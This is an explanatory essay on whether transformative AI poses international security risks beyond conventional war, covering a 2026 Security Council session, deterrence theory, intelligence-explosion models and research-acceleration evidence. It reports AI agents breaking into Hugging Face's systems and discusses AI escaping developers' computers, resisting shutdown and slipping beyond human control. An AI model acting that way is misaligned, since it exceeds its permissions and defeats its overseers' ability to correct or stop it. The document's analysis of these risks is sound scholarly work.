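# Whether transformative AI would create international security risks beyond conventional war

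## What the question means and where it came from

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society and the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Since the 1950s, some scientists and philosophers have argued that technological change on that scale could endanger states even without an invasion, and most who make this argument now are thinking of AI. On 23 September 2026, the United Nations Security Council, the 15-member body responsible for international peace and security, heard a version of the argument from people who build AI.

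### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). France, which held the presidency in September 2026, planned a session on a narrower subject. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the session as the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including a possible loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes it easier to get expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Speaking to reporters beforehand, a European diplomat asked whether algorithms interacting with each other could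 one day trigger a war, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip beyond human control*.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the UN Security Council by video that AI was the most important global security issue. According to Stanciuc's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026), he was concerned that terrorists might use AI to build biological weapons and that models might advance beyond their developers' ability to control them. He thought both dangers warranted the Council's attention, not only that of economic or technology ministries. His requests were fairly modest. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists narrow agreements that every country could support (such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons), ways for states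 to verify one another's commitments, and common testing standards with a system for notifying others of serious incidents.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He also feared that somebody would keep control and have too much of it. He said that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose a worldview on everyone else, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

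Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, named misuse, concentration of power and loss of control together as risks of AI. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he called for governments to license the most advanced AI as they license medicines, aircraft and nuclear power. He also said that AI companies claim "they would slow down if they could", and argued that they can, despite the race between them.

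The two leading AI powers answered differently, though neither disputed that the technology matters enormously. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said its rapid advance was no reason to pause development or build new structures of global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly. He asked for more cooperation and more open-source AI, and dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he insisted AI should not become a game for rich countries. Much of both replies concerned who leads and who writes the rules, which are common subjects of great-power rivalry.

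Amodei and Altman sell the technology they were warning about, and Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the warnings are a marketing stunt. He answered that independent experts had validated the dangerous behaviour of AI agents in the preceding months, including OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His answer is reasonable for the incidents, but it gives much less support to the claim that AI could endanger humanity as a whole, which is a forecast and needs its own arguments. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had more reason than most to be alarmed, yet he warned the Council against science-fiction imagery. He thought the biggest risk was "asymmetry", where attackers have powerful AI but defenders don't, or a few countries have it but the rest don't.

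### What the terms mean

People at the UN that week used different terms for advanced AI and meant different things by them. Kratsios called the United States "the leader in frontier superintelligence", evidently referring to systems that American companies already run. Amodei spoke of "a country of geniuses in a data center", which was still a year or two away. An argument about whether AI endangers states can go wrong before anyone looks at the evidence if the participants have different systems in mind.

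Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" in 2016 by its effects, which he compared to those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He deliberately left open which abilities the systems would need. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is instead defined by abilities, as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Writers differ on how capable those humans must be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires AI to match the *most* competent humans. Two people can therefore agree about what every existing system can do and still disagree about when AGI will arrive, or whether it already has.

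Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every cognitive field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the gap might be as wide as the one between humans and frogs or fieldmice.

One process that might lead there is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and progress accelerates. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Bengio explains why this could happen fast. If a laboratory trained a system as good at AI research as its best few researchers, it could run many copies at once. Training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and using such chips to run copies afterwards would give the laboratory what Bengio estimates to be the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of automated workers. Those workers would help design a better successor, which would do the same. He reports that some experts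 expect the passage from AGI to superintelligence to take between a few months and a few years. Rendall and colleagues add that the loop could also run through hardware, if AI helps design better chips and make more of them. They also note the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything.

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point when technological change becomes too fast for humans to foresee or steer. The term describes a limit on human understanding more than a kind of machine, and few of the security arguments depend on the idea.

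These developments need not occur together. AI that only sped up chemistry, drug design and chip-making might transform the economy without being general. AGI that was expensive to run, or that firms were slow to adopt, might exist for years without transforming much. An intelligence explosion could stop after a few rounds, and superintelligence could arrive gradually without one. These differences matter a good deal to governments. The fear that a rival could pull decisively ahead within months depends on something like an intelligence explosion, but the fear that a small group could get expert help with a pathogen does not, and it may not even require AGI.

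### A few ideas from international relations

Scholars of international relations begin from the absence of a world government, which they call anarchy, though they don't mean chaos. A state under threat has no higher authority that can reliably protect it or force its neighbours to keep their promises. The UN Security Council is only a partial exception, since any of its five permanent members can veto action against itself.

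The security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950, follows from this. When one state acts to protect itself, it makes others less safe and leads them to respond, so all may end up worse off even though none wanted a fight. The dilemma is most severe when states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI looks like a severe case because a large data centre can serve hospitals, cyber defence or weapons design, and Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could look at the same facts and disagree about which was ahead.

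Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that the consequences would outweigh the gains. Between nuclear powers it rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked with them. States protect this ability by hiding some of their weapons, for example on submarines, or by moving them around on mobile launchers. If a surprise attack could destroy all of a state's weapons, that state would have reason to fire early in a crisis, and its rival would know that. This is why some analysts fear an AI that could find submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if they used superintelligence. They also observe that a groundless fear of a first strike could still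 make states quicker to launch.

Preventive war is war that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. It differs from a pre-emptive attack, in which a state strikes because it believes an enemy is about to strike first. The motive is very old. Thucydides traced the war between Athens and Sparta to Spartan fear of Athenian growth. A state can have this motive even if its rival has done nothing hostile and has no plans to. It needs only to believe that the rival is growing fast and that nobody will be able to hold the rival to good behaviour once it is stronger.

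Each of these ideas assumes a world of several states, and some people claim that AI would end that arrangement. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could take international relations from anarchy to hierarchy. An AI that had escaped human control might itself be at the top of that hierarchy.

### The first statements of the claim

The earliest part of the claim concerned the scale and speed of technology in general. In June 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb and had just joined the US Atomic Energy Commission, published *Can We Survive Technology?* in the magazine *Fortune*. He argued that earlier industrial growth had room to spread, but that by the 1950s the effects of new technology reached across the whole earth while political units had not grown. States had therefore become too small and too poorly organised for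 the forces they commanded. His examples included nuclear weapons and deliberate control of the climate, which would let one country change the weather of others and would tie their affairs together more tightly than the threat of war had done. He discussed automation, but not as a threat in its own right. He did not believe in prohibition because he thought useful and harmful techniques were too closely related for anyone to separate. The word "singularity" is also traced to him through his friend Stanisław Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with him about accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history.

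Irving John Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good concluded that the machine could design a better one and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He mostly favoured building it, and opened his article by claiming that human survival depended on doing so early. His one famous reservation was that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He was describing a danger to humanity in general, and wrote almost nothing about rivalry between states.

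Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, introduced competition between states into the discussion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993, he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought governments could not stop it even if all of them understood the threat and feared it. Every advance in automation brings an economic and military advantage, so a country that forbids such advances merely ensures "that someone else will get them first". Fear of falling behind would therefore drive each state towards an outcome that might destroy them all. In his 2026 speech, Bengio in effect denied that states are helpless in this way.

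Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong were among the first to treat transformative AI as an arms control problem, in *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions*, a paper for a 2009 conference on computing and philosophy. They reasoned that if an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into military dominance, states would have strong incentives to race and to take safety risks they would otherwise avoid. But losing control of the AI would hurt the winner of the race as well as the losers, so rivals also have a shared reason for restraint. Whether the incentive to race or the incentive to cooperate would be stronger is still unsettled.

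The fullest early statement is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He gave the name "decisive strategic advantage" to a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. He argued that its likelihood depends on how long AI takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it, compared with the time separating the leading project from the next. If the transition takes days and the gap is several months, the leader finishes before anyone else has started. If it takes decades, rivals have time to copy, steal or catch up, and several powers probably remain. Bostrom thought the winner might be a state, a smaller group or the AI itself. In each case, the danger for other states was that they would permanently lose their independence.

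These writers made their arguments before there was evidence to test them. None of them had an AI system that could do a researcher's work, and they assumed the steps that matter most, that better AI would speed up technological progress and that faster progress would lead to usable power.

### Governments and defence institutes since 2025

For a long time few people outside computing and philosophy paid the question much attention. Rendall and colleagues observe that scholars of international relations had concentrated overwhelmingly on narrow AI, which works only within particular domains. Official interest in the broader question was visible by late 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In 2025 RAND, an American research institute with long ties to the US military, published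 a list of five hard national-security problems that AGI would raise. It then published a collection of essays on the AI race and international security, including one in which Fearon set out his doubts.

The UN General Assembly also created its scientific panel in 2025. That September, speakers at an open debate in the Council called the misuse or weaponisation of AI a possible existential threat, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. A year later, 128 of 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The increase shows growing attention rather than agreement, since many of the speakers who mentioned AI were concerned with fair access or accountability.

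Donald Trump told the same Assembly that he would not stifle "something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". That is close to the definition of transformative AI, and he took it as a reason to stay ahead of China. Two days later he received Xi Jinping at the White House. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Xi said there that both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control. The meeting led to what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents.

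## How these risks differ from ordinary military competition

The United States and China armed against, deterred and spied on each other long before either had capable AI, and they would continue without it. This ordinary military competition includes nuclear weapons and narrow military AI, such as software that identifies targets in satellite images. If transformative AI only improved the capabilities both sides already have, the danger might grow, but governments would recognise it and have decades of practice in managing it. The stronger claim is that some of the risks differ in kind from those of ordinary military competition.

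### Three meanings of "beyond conventional war"

The claim that AI creates dangers beyond conventional war can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

Some people who warn of these risks mean that AI could shift power between states fast enough to cause a war. The war might be conventional or nuclear. It would be a preventive war, unusual mainly because the attacker expected a rival's AI to leave it helpless within a year or two. Anyone making this claim has to show that AI can shift power that quickly, that governments would notice in time to act, and that they would prefer fighting to the alternatives.

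Others mean that serious harm could cross borders without a war between states. A pandemic engineered by a small group, for example, would kill people in most countries. This claim depends on how much AI would help such a group, and hardly at all on which country leads in AI.

Still others mean that the threat might not come from a state, or perhaps even from a human. The clearest example is an AI system that acts against its developers' wishes and that nobody can readily stop, though an engineered pandemic released by a terrorist group would also count. Proponents of this view have to show that AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them, that they can do serious damage in the process, and that people could not shut them down in time.

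Nuclear war is hard to place in this scheme. It is not conventional war, and it could kill more people than almost anything else humans might do, but states have lived with the danger since the middle of the last century. An AI race that might end in a nuclear exchange would therefore bring a new kind of risk only if AI opened a new route to nuclear war or weakened the restraints on it. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might do both, because a race would encourage governments to let machines take part in launch decisions, and because the superpowers have no procedures for crises involving AI cleverer than people. They also mention that the Soviet Union had already partly automated its launch decisions with its "dead hand" system, so this route is not wholly new.

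### Mitre and Predd's five problems

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND listed five national-security problems in February 2025, and Mitre explained them to a US Senate subcommittee the following month. In *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked the senators to imagine an AI laboratory announcing that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. He considered this plausible enough to plan for but did not claim that it would happen.

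Mitre said AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives a decisive edge to whoever has it first, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot retaliate in kind. AGI might also change what makes states powerful. It could shift the balance between hiding forces and finding them, or between a few precise weapons and many cheap ones. Mitre concludes from the history of military innovation that adopting a technology well matters more than achieving it first, so the laboratory that reached AGI first would not necessarily give its country the advantage.

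Mitre also feared that AGI could act as a "malicious mentor", guiding people without expertise through the steps of making a dangerous weapon. He acknowledged that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but he thought the practical barriers were falling too, partly because AI agents can carry out some of the tasks themselves.

The next risk on the list is that AI systems could become actors in their own right. An AGI that is very good at programming might escape its developers' computers and operate across the internet in ways they never intended. In the extreme case, its objectives would give it a reason to resist being turned off. The remaining problem is instability. Governments racing towards AGI would act on what they believed their rivals were about to achieve, and a mistaken belief could lead to an arms build-up or a pre-emptive attack.

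Wonder weapons, shifts in power and instability all involve rivalry between states, and governments worried about each of them long before computers existed. Of the listed risks, only those from non-experts and artificial entities go beyond ordinary military competition.

The political scientist James Fearon assesses the same five problems in his essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that Mitre and Predd helped to edit. He considers wonder weapons and shifts in the balance of power too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or pre-emptive attacks. He doubts that superintelligence could undo nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still destroy some of an attacker's cities is too dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's AI is. He thinks governments should focus more on non-experts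 with weapons of mass destruction and, to some extent, on instability. He says he has no considered view on artificial entities.

Fearon also extends the worry about non-experts to what he calls mass subversion. AI could help individuals and small groups design influence campaigns that spread distrust until a society can no longer act together, even to deal with AI. He concedes that this is already happening and "does not even need that much help from AI". He likewise expects AGI to worsen an existing trend in terrorism. His top concerns therefore differ from existing threats in degree, but they could still be serious. If ten times as many people could make a pathogen capable of starting a pandemic, governments would face a much worse problem, even though the idea of biological terrorism is old.

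Several other contributors to the collection also take instability seriously, but they disagree about its source. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals have, and she suggests that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because competitors cut corners on safety. Karl Mueller emphasises that leaders act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. Of Mitre and Predd's five problems, instability seems to have the widest support among these writers, probably because it depends least on what the technology can do and requires only that governments believe something decisive is coming.

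Rendall and colleagues divide the dangers of a race between the United States and China into being overtaken by the rival, triggering a war, and losing control of the AI. They regard the first two as new versions of old concerns and only loss of control as new, and they call any analysis that omits it "drastically incomplete". Fearon broadly agrees with them about which dangers are familiar. Beyond those, Fearon is most worried by small groups with terrible weapons and does not discuss AI systems with agency, but this difference does not refute either view.

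Fearon has not examined loss of control, the question that matters most to Rendall and colleagues, so we can learn little about it from his scepticism about wonder weapons.

### Harm that nobody intends

These lists sort dangers by what happens, while *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) focused more on how dangers arise. Analysts usually divided AI risks into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in what may be a long chain of causes. They proposed a "structural" perspective, which looks at how a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives until even competent and well-meaning people make dangerous choices.

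Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railways of 1914 as an example. The timetables interlocked, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this contributed to a war that resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. The railways worked as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the case illustrates the mechanism but does not prove it.

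One way to recognise a structural risk is to ask whether it would remain if one person had behaved differently. If a terrorist changes his mind, his planned attack does not happen. But if AI made several nuclear powers doubt their second-strike capability and feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, replacing one nervous leader with a calm one would leave most of that pressure in place. A resulting war might not involve any AI systems.

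Competition can also cause accidents that look simple. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigations later showed that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive system would look bad beside their competitors' cars. Legislatures and courts can change such incentives within a country, but nobody has the authority to change them between countries. Rivalry between states could therefore lead to a laboratory losing control of an AI system.

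Structural risks are not necessarily new, however, since the security dilemma is a structural idea much older than AI. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* also points out that the category overlaps with both misuse and accident. It seems more useful to consider the role of structure in every case than to treat structural risks as a separate group.

### Three tests

In ordinary military competition, one state uses or threatens force against another. Three questions help to judge how much a risk differs from this.

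One difference is who causes the harm. If a government causes it, other governments know whom to threaten and whom to negotiate with, but they may not if a small group or an AI system is responsible. An account of who caused the harm should also include whoever made it likely, such as a company that released an unsafe system under pressure from competitors.

Does the harm need organised force between states? An invasion does. An epidemic does not, and neither does the theft of secrets.

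These risks can be difficult to limit through deterrence or arms control. Deterrence by punishment requires an attacker whom the victim can identify and who has something to lose. Mueller notes that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations may stay covert, which weakens the threat of retaliation. Defenders can still try what he calls denial, making an attack look unlikely to succeed, without knowing who the attacker will be. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are closely integrated and often functionally identical. Inspectors could verify a limit only by looking deep into a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example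 through watermarks or separate hardware.

| Case | Who does the harm? | Does it need organised force between states? | Can deterrence or arms control reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone swarms | A state's armed forces | Yes | Deterrence can, especially if the target has nuclear weapons. Arms control would struggle to separate military AI from civilian AI. |
| AI-run espionage | Usually a state, which may hide its part | No | Punishment works only if the victim can identify the spy. Arms control hardly applies. |
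| Engineered pandemic | A small group, or possibly a state | No | Threats may not move a group with no territory. States could agree to restrict dangerous capabilities, but the same capabilities have peaceful uses. |
| An AI agent's unauthorised break-in | The AI agent, with a developer responsible for it | No | Nobody can rely on threats to stop the agent. Law and agreements between states can reach the developer. |
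| Peaceful economic domination | A state and its companies, perhaps acting lawfully | No | There is no attack to deter, and arms control does not cover ordinary trade. |

Drone swarms are the clearest example of ordinary military competition, even though the technology is new. Fearon expects that a nuclear-armed state would remain dangerous to invade even if the attacker had drone swarms.

States have always spied on each other, so espionage is not a new kind of danger, even though it involves no battle. But AI could change its consequences. Rendall and colleagues describe a state that enters a confrontation without knowing that a rival has already compromised its systems. Both sides might then go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. Such misjudgements have led to war before, but AI could make them more likely.

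An engineered pandemic differs much more from ordinary military competition if a small group is responsible. If a government released the pathogen, other governments could threaten to retaliate, provided they could trace the release. Fearon sees a possible common interest between the United States and China in keeping such capabilities from terrorists, but he expects the peaceful uses of AI to make this extremely difficult.

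The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the only case in the table that could have happened without a human choosing the victim. But OpenAI could still be questioned and, if necessary, regulated. A system that its developer could no longer control would be a much harder problem, because pressure on the developer would not stop it.

Whether economic domination counts as a security risk depends on how one defines security. Fearon argues that even enormous growth from AGI would not let a country take territory from a nuclear-armed rival. But a weaker country could keep its territory and still have few real choices about its economy or laws.

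A war caused by a sudden shift of power would look ordinary on all three tests, since states would fight it with organised force and deterrence might prevent it. The speed of the shift could set it apart, but how fast the shift would be is an empirical question.

### Whether "security" is the right word

Some analysts define "security" very broadly. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) includes crime, food, energy and the environment in national security. It followed a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, held with the Canadian government. Only one of the report's six AI risks is war caused by competition between AI superpowers. The other five are attacks by rogue actors, national decline from adopting AI too slowly, the gradual loss of human decision-making from adopting it too much, global tyranny, and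 a rogue superintelligence. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, also uses a "deliberately broad" definition, but covers only peace and stability in relations among states.

Scholars had a similar dispute at the end of the Cold War. In *New Security Thinking*, Florini and Simmons (1998) trace much of it to a 1983 article by the political scientist Richard Ullman. He defined a threat to national security as something that could drastically worsen the lives of a state's inhabitants over a fairly short time, or significantly narrow the choices open to its government or to private people and groups. He wanted governments to give problems such as resource scarcity and migration the kind of attention they gave to foreign armies. Every case in the table, including peaceful economic domination, could meet his definition if it were serious enough.

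In *The Renaissance of Security Studies*, Walt (1991) preferred to confine security studies to "the threat, use, and control of military force". He agreed that states face other dangers and that scholars should study them, but he argued that treating disease, child abuse and recessions as security issues would make the field lose its coherence and make solutions to any of these problems harder to find.

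Daniel Deudney made a more detailed objection in 1990 and restated it the following year in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He argued that environmental damage has little in common with organised violence. Old age and accidents also kill people, but nobody calls them security threats. Pollution crosses borders, and the people who cause it often live in the same country as those it harms. It is usually a side effect, whereas states prepare for war on purpose. Armies are secretive and hierarchical, while environmental repair requires almost everyone to change how they build, farm and manufacture. Deudney also feared that the language of national security would encourage its habits of thought, especially dividing the world into "us" and "them".

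By 1995, Ullman had partly changed his mind. He now thought that calling something a national-security problem only caused confusion if a state's "organs of violence" were unlikely to be part of the solution.

These objections are weak against counting a deliberate pandemic as a security risk, because terrorists who release a pathogen intend to kill, and police and intelligence services would clearly have a part in stopping them. The objections are much stronger against counting slow adoption of AI or a rival's commercial success. Those may be serious problems, but a finance ministry is better placed than an army to handle them, unless the stronger country starts using its position to coerce others.

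Harm from AI systems acting on their own falls somewhere between violence and pollution. It may be unintended, like an industrial accident, but unlike pollution, an AI agent can search for weaknesses and try another route when a defence stops it. Almost everybody contributes to environmental damage, whereas only a small number of companies build the most advanced AI, so governments could regulate it without changing how everyone lives. Most of the people who understand these systems best work for those companies, and soldiers would often have little to add.

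Deudney's worry about "us" and "them" may apply more strongly to AI than to the environment. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing to AGI encourages states and companies to neglect safety, which makes loss of control more likely. They quote Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If calling AI a "national security" issue leads governments to conclude that they must build AGI first, the label will increase the danger it was meant to highlight.

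There is some precedent for addressing a danger without calling it a security threat. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?* reports political scientist Marc Levy's view that the American response to ozone depletion in the late 1980s may have worked so well partly because people saw it as a public-health and chemical hazard. He thought a security alarm might have drawn more attention to the costs of acting. This is only one case, and manufacturers could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, whereas no government has a harmless substitute for advanced AI. Deudney's own 2024 article with Devanshu Singh, on the problem of controlling superintelligence, uses the phrase "public safety" in its title.

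## Whether AI could make technology change faster than states can adapt

Many of the dangers described so far would worry governments less if they had decades to prepare. The argument that they will not is that AI would do much of the work of scientific research, and the extra research would lead to new technology, including weapons. Governments, armies and treaties change more slowly because they depend on people meeting, arguing and voting, so new dangers would arrive before anyone had built safeguards against them.

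Each step needs its own evidence. Someone could believe that AI will produce many more scientific ideas but doubt that working machines will follow much sooner. Even someone who accepts that the machines will come could expect governments to keep up, since governments will have AI too.

### A century in a decade

To show what much faster technological change might be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the scientific and engineering achievements of 1925 to 2025 all happening in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose his response to Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they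 had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

Arms control would have had to move just as fast. The first nuclear test took place in July 1945, and states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, in July 1968. At ten times the speed, those 23 years would have been about 28 months. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China would have tested their first bombs within the first two years. The Cuban missile crisis would have come after about 21 months, and states would have had about seven more months to finish the treaty.

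MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that human thought and conversation would not speed up along with technology. If everything sped up together, it would make no difference, because the same events would just happen sooner. They suggest imagining that technology developed at its historical pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They think something like this will probably happen, mainly because AI's capacity for cognitive work is growing much faster than the human research effort. The human effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. In 2025 they estimated that AI's capacity was growing about 25-fold a year, as companies trained larger models, found better algorithms and bought more chips. AI still did little of the world's research, so this growth hardly affected the combined research effort of humans and AI. Once AI could do about as much research as all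 human researchers, the combined effort would start to grow roughly as fast as AI's capacity.

Research has diminishing returns, since the easy discoveries come first and researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress in that time. In their conservative scenario, power shortages stop companies from training larger models, and AI does not accelerate its own improvement. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years. In their simple model, that growth produces more than 300 years of progress.

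The conservative scenario could therefore happen without an intelligence explosion, but it requires both AI that can replace human researchers across most fields and a steady supply of laboratories, materials and experiments for that AI to use.

### The growth equation

Faster scenarios add an intelligence explosion. Economists and philosophers often describe its feedback loop with a single equation:

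dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is how capable AI is, dA/dt is how quickly it is improving, k sets the initial pace, and r measures how strongly existing capability helps to produce more. If r is below 1, AI keeps improving but its percentage growth rate falls. If r is 1, growth is exponential, with a constant percentage rate. If r is above 1, the percentage rate rises, and A goes to infinity at a definite date.

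Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, so AI initially improves by 10 percent a year whatever r is. If r is 1.5, A reaches infinity in 1 ÷ (k × (r − 1)) = 1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5) = 20 years. The last column of the table uses the same numbers but has AI improve only once a year.

| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 1.5, one improvement a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 | 3.4 |
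| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 | 9.2 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 | 34 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite | 53 |

For the first ten years the columns look fairly similar, and an analyst with noisy data might struggle to tell them apart.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that explosive growth would last. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, and that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. He also cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have produced only steady gains at tasks such as chess.

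The chess evidence is weaker than it looks. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that chess ratings use a logarithmic scale. A steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so the same history can look linear or exponential depending on the measure. Thorstad's point about ideas has better support. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that steady progress has required ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. AI might supply that effort, but nobody has good measurements of the quantities that determine whether it could supply enough.

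Ord has a different objection to the infinite case. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a new model must be designed, trained and put to work before it can help to build the next one. If the time this takes, which he calls the generation time, can never fall below some minimum, whether a month or a minute, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period and AI cannot reach infinity by a fixed date. That is why the last column of the table reaches 53 in year 20. An infinite result would require the time per round to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the first round took two years, the second one year and the third six months, with each later round taking half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into four years.

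Ord thinks this is very unlikely. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and improving how companies train models takes months. AI can rewrite some of the software around a model in seconds, but he expects these improvements to run out if the model stays the same. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up as AI took over from humans, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and eventually level off.

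This should not reassure governments much. Ord himself stresses that even if AI only made AI research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would arrive every year. He also warns that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what comes next. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

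### What the evidence of 2026 supports

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would take. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse reported that this length had been doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

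The measure has serious limits. Its tasks take humans at most 16 hours, and METR says it cannot use them to estimate longer time horizons. Ord adds that a model could have an infinite time horizon just by never failing at routine computer work. Such a model might still be bad at learning from a few examples or having original ideas, both of which matter in research.

Reports from people who use AI in their work are more relevant, though they depend on people judging their own productivity. According to Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers in a METR survey said in 2026 that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company described that April, made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high. In early 2025, METR researchers studied experienced programmers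 and found that AI made the programmers less productive.

Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time. This is evidence that AI can help with judgement as well as with writing code, although Anthropic was assessing its own models.

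Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether such help is enough to make acceleration self-sustaining, so that progress keeps speeding up even if companies add no more researchers or chips. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve in response to more research, how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. On that scale, they estimate the response of algorithms to research at about 1 and the response of capability to algorithms at about 6.5. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

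To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI made researchers four times as productive between the two models, their productivity rose about 9 percent with each point. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make them about nine times as productive. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is probably getting stronger.

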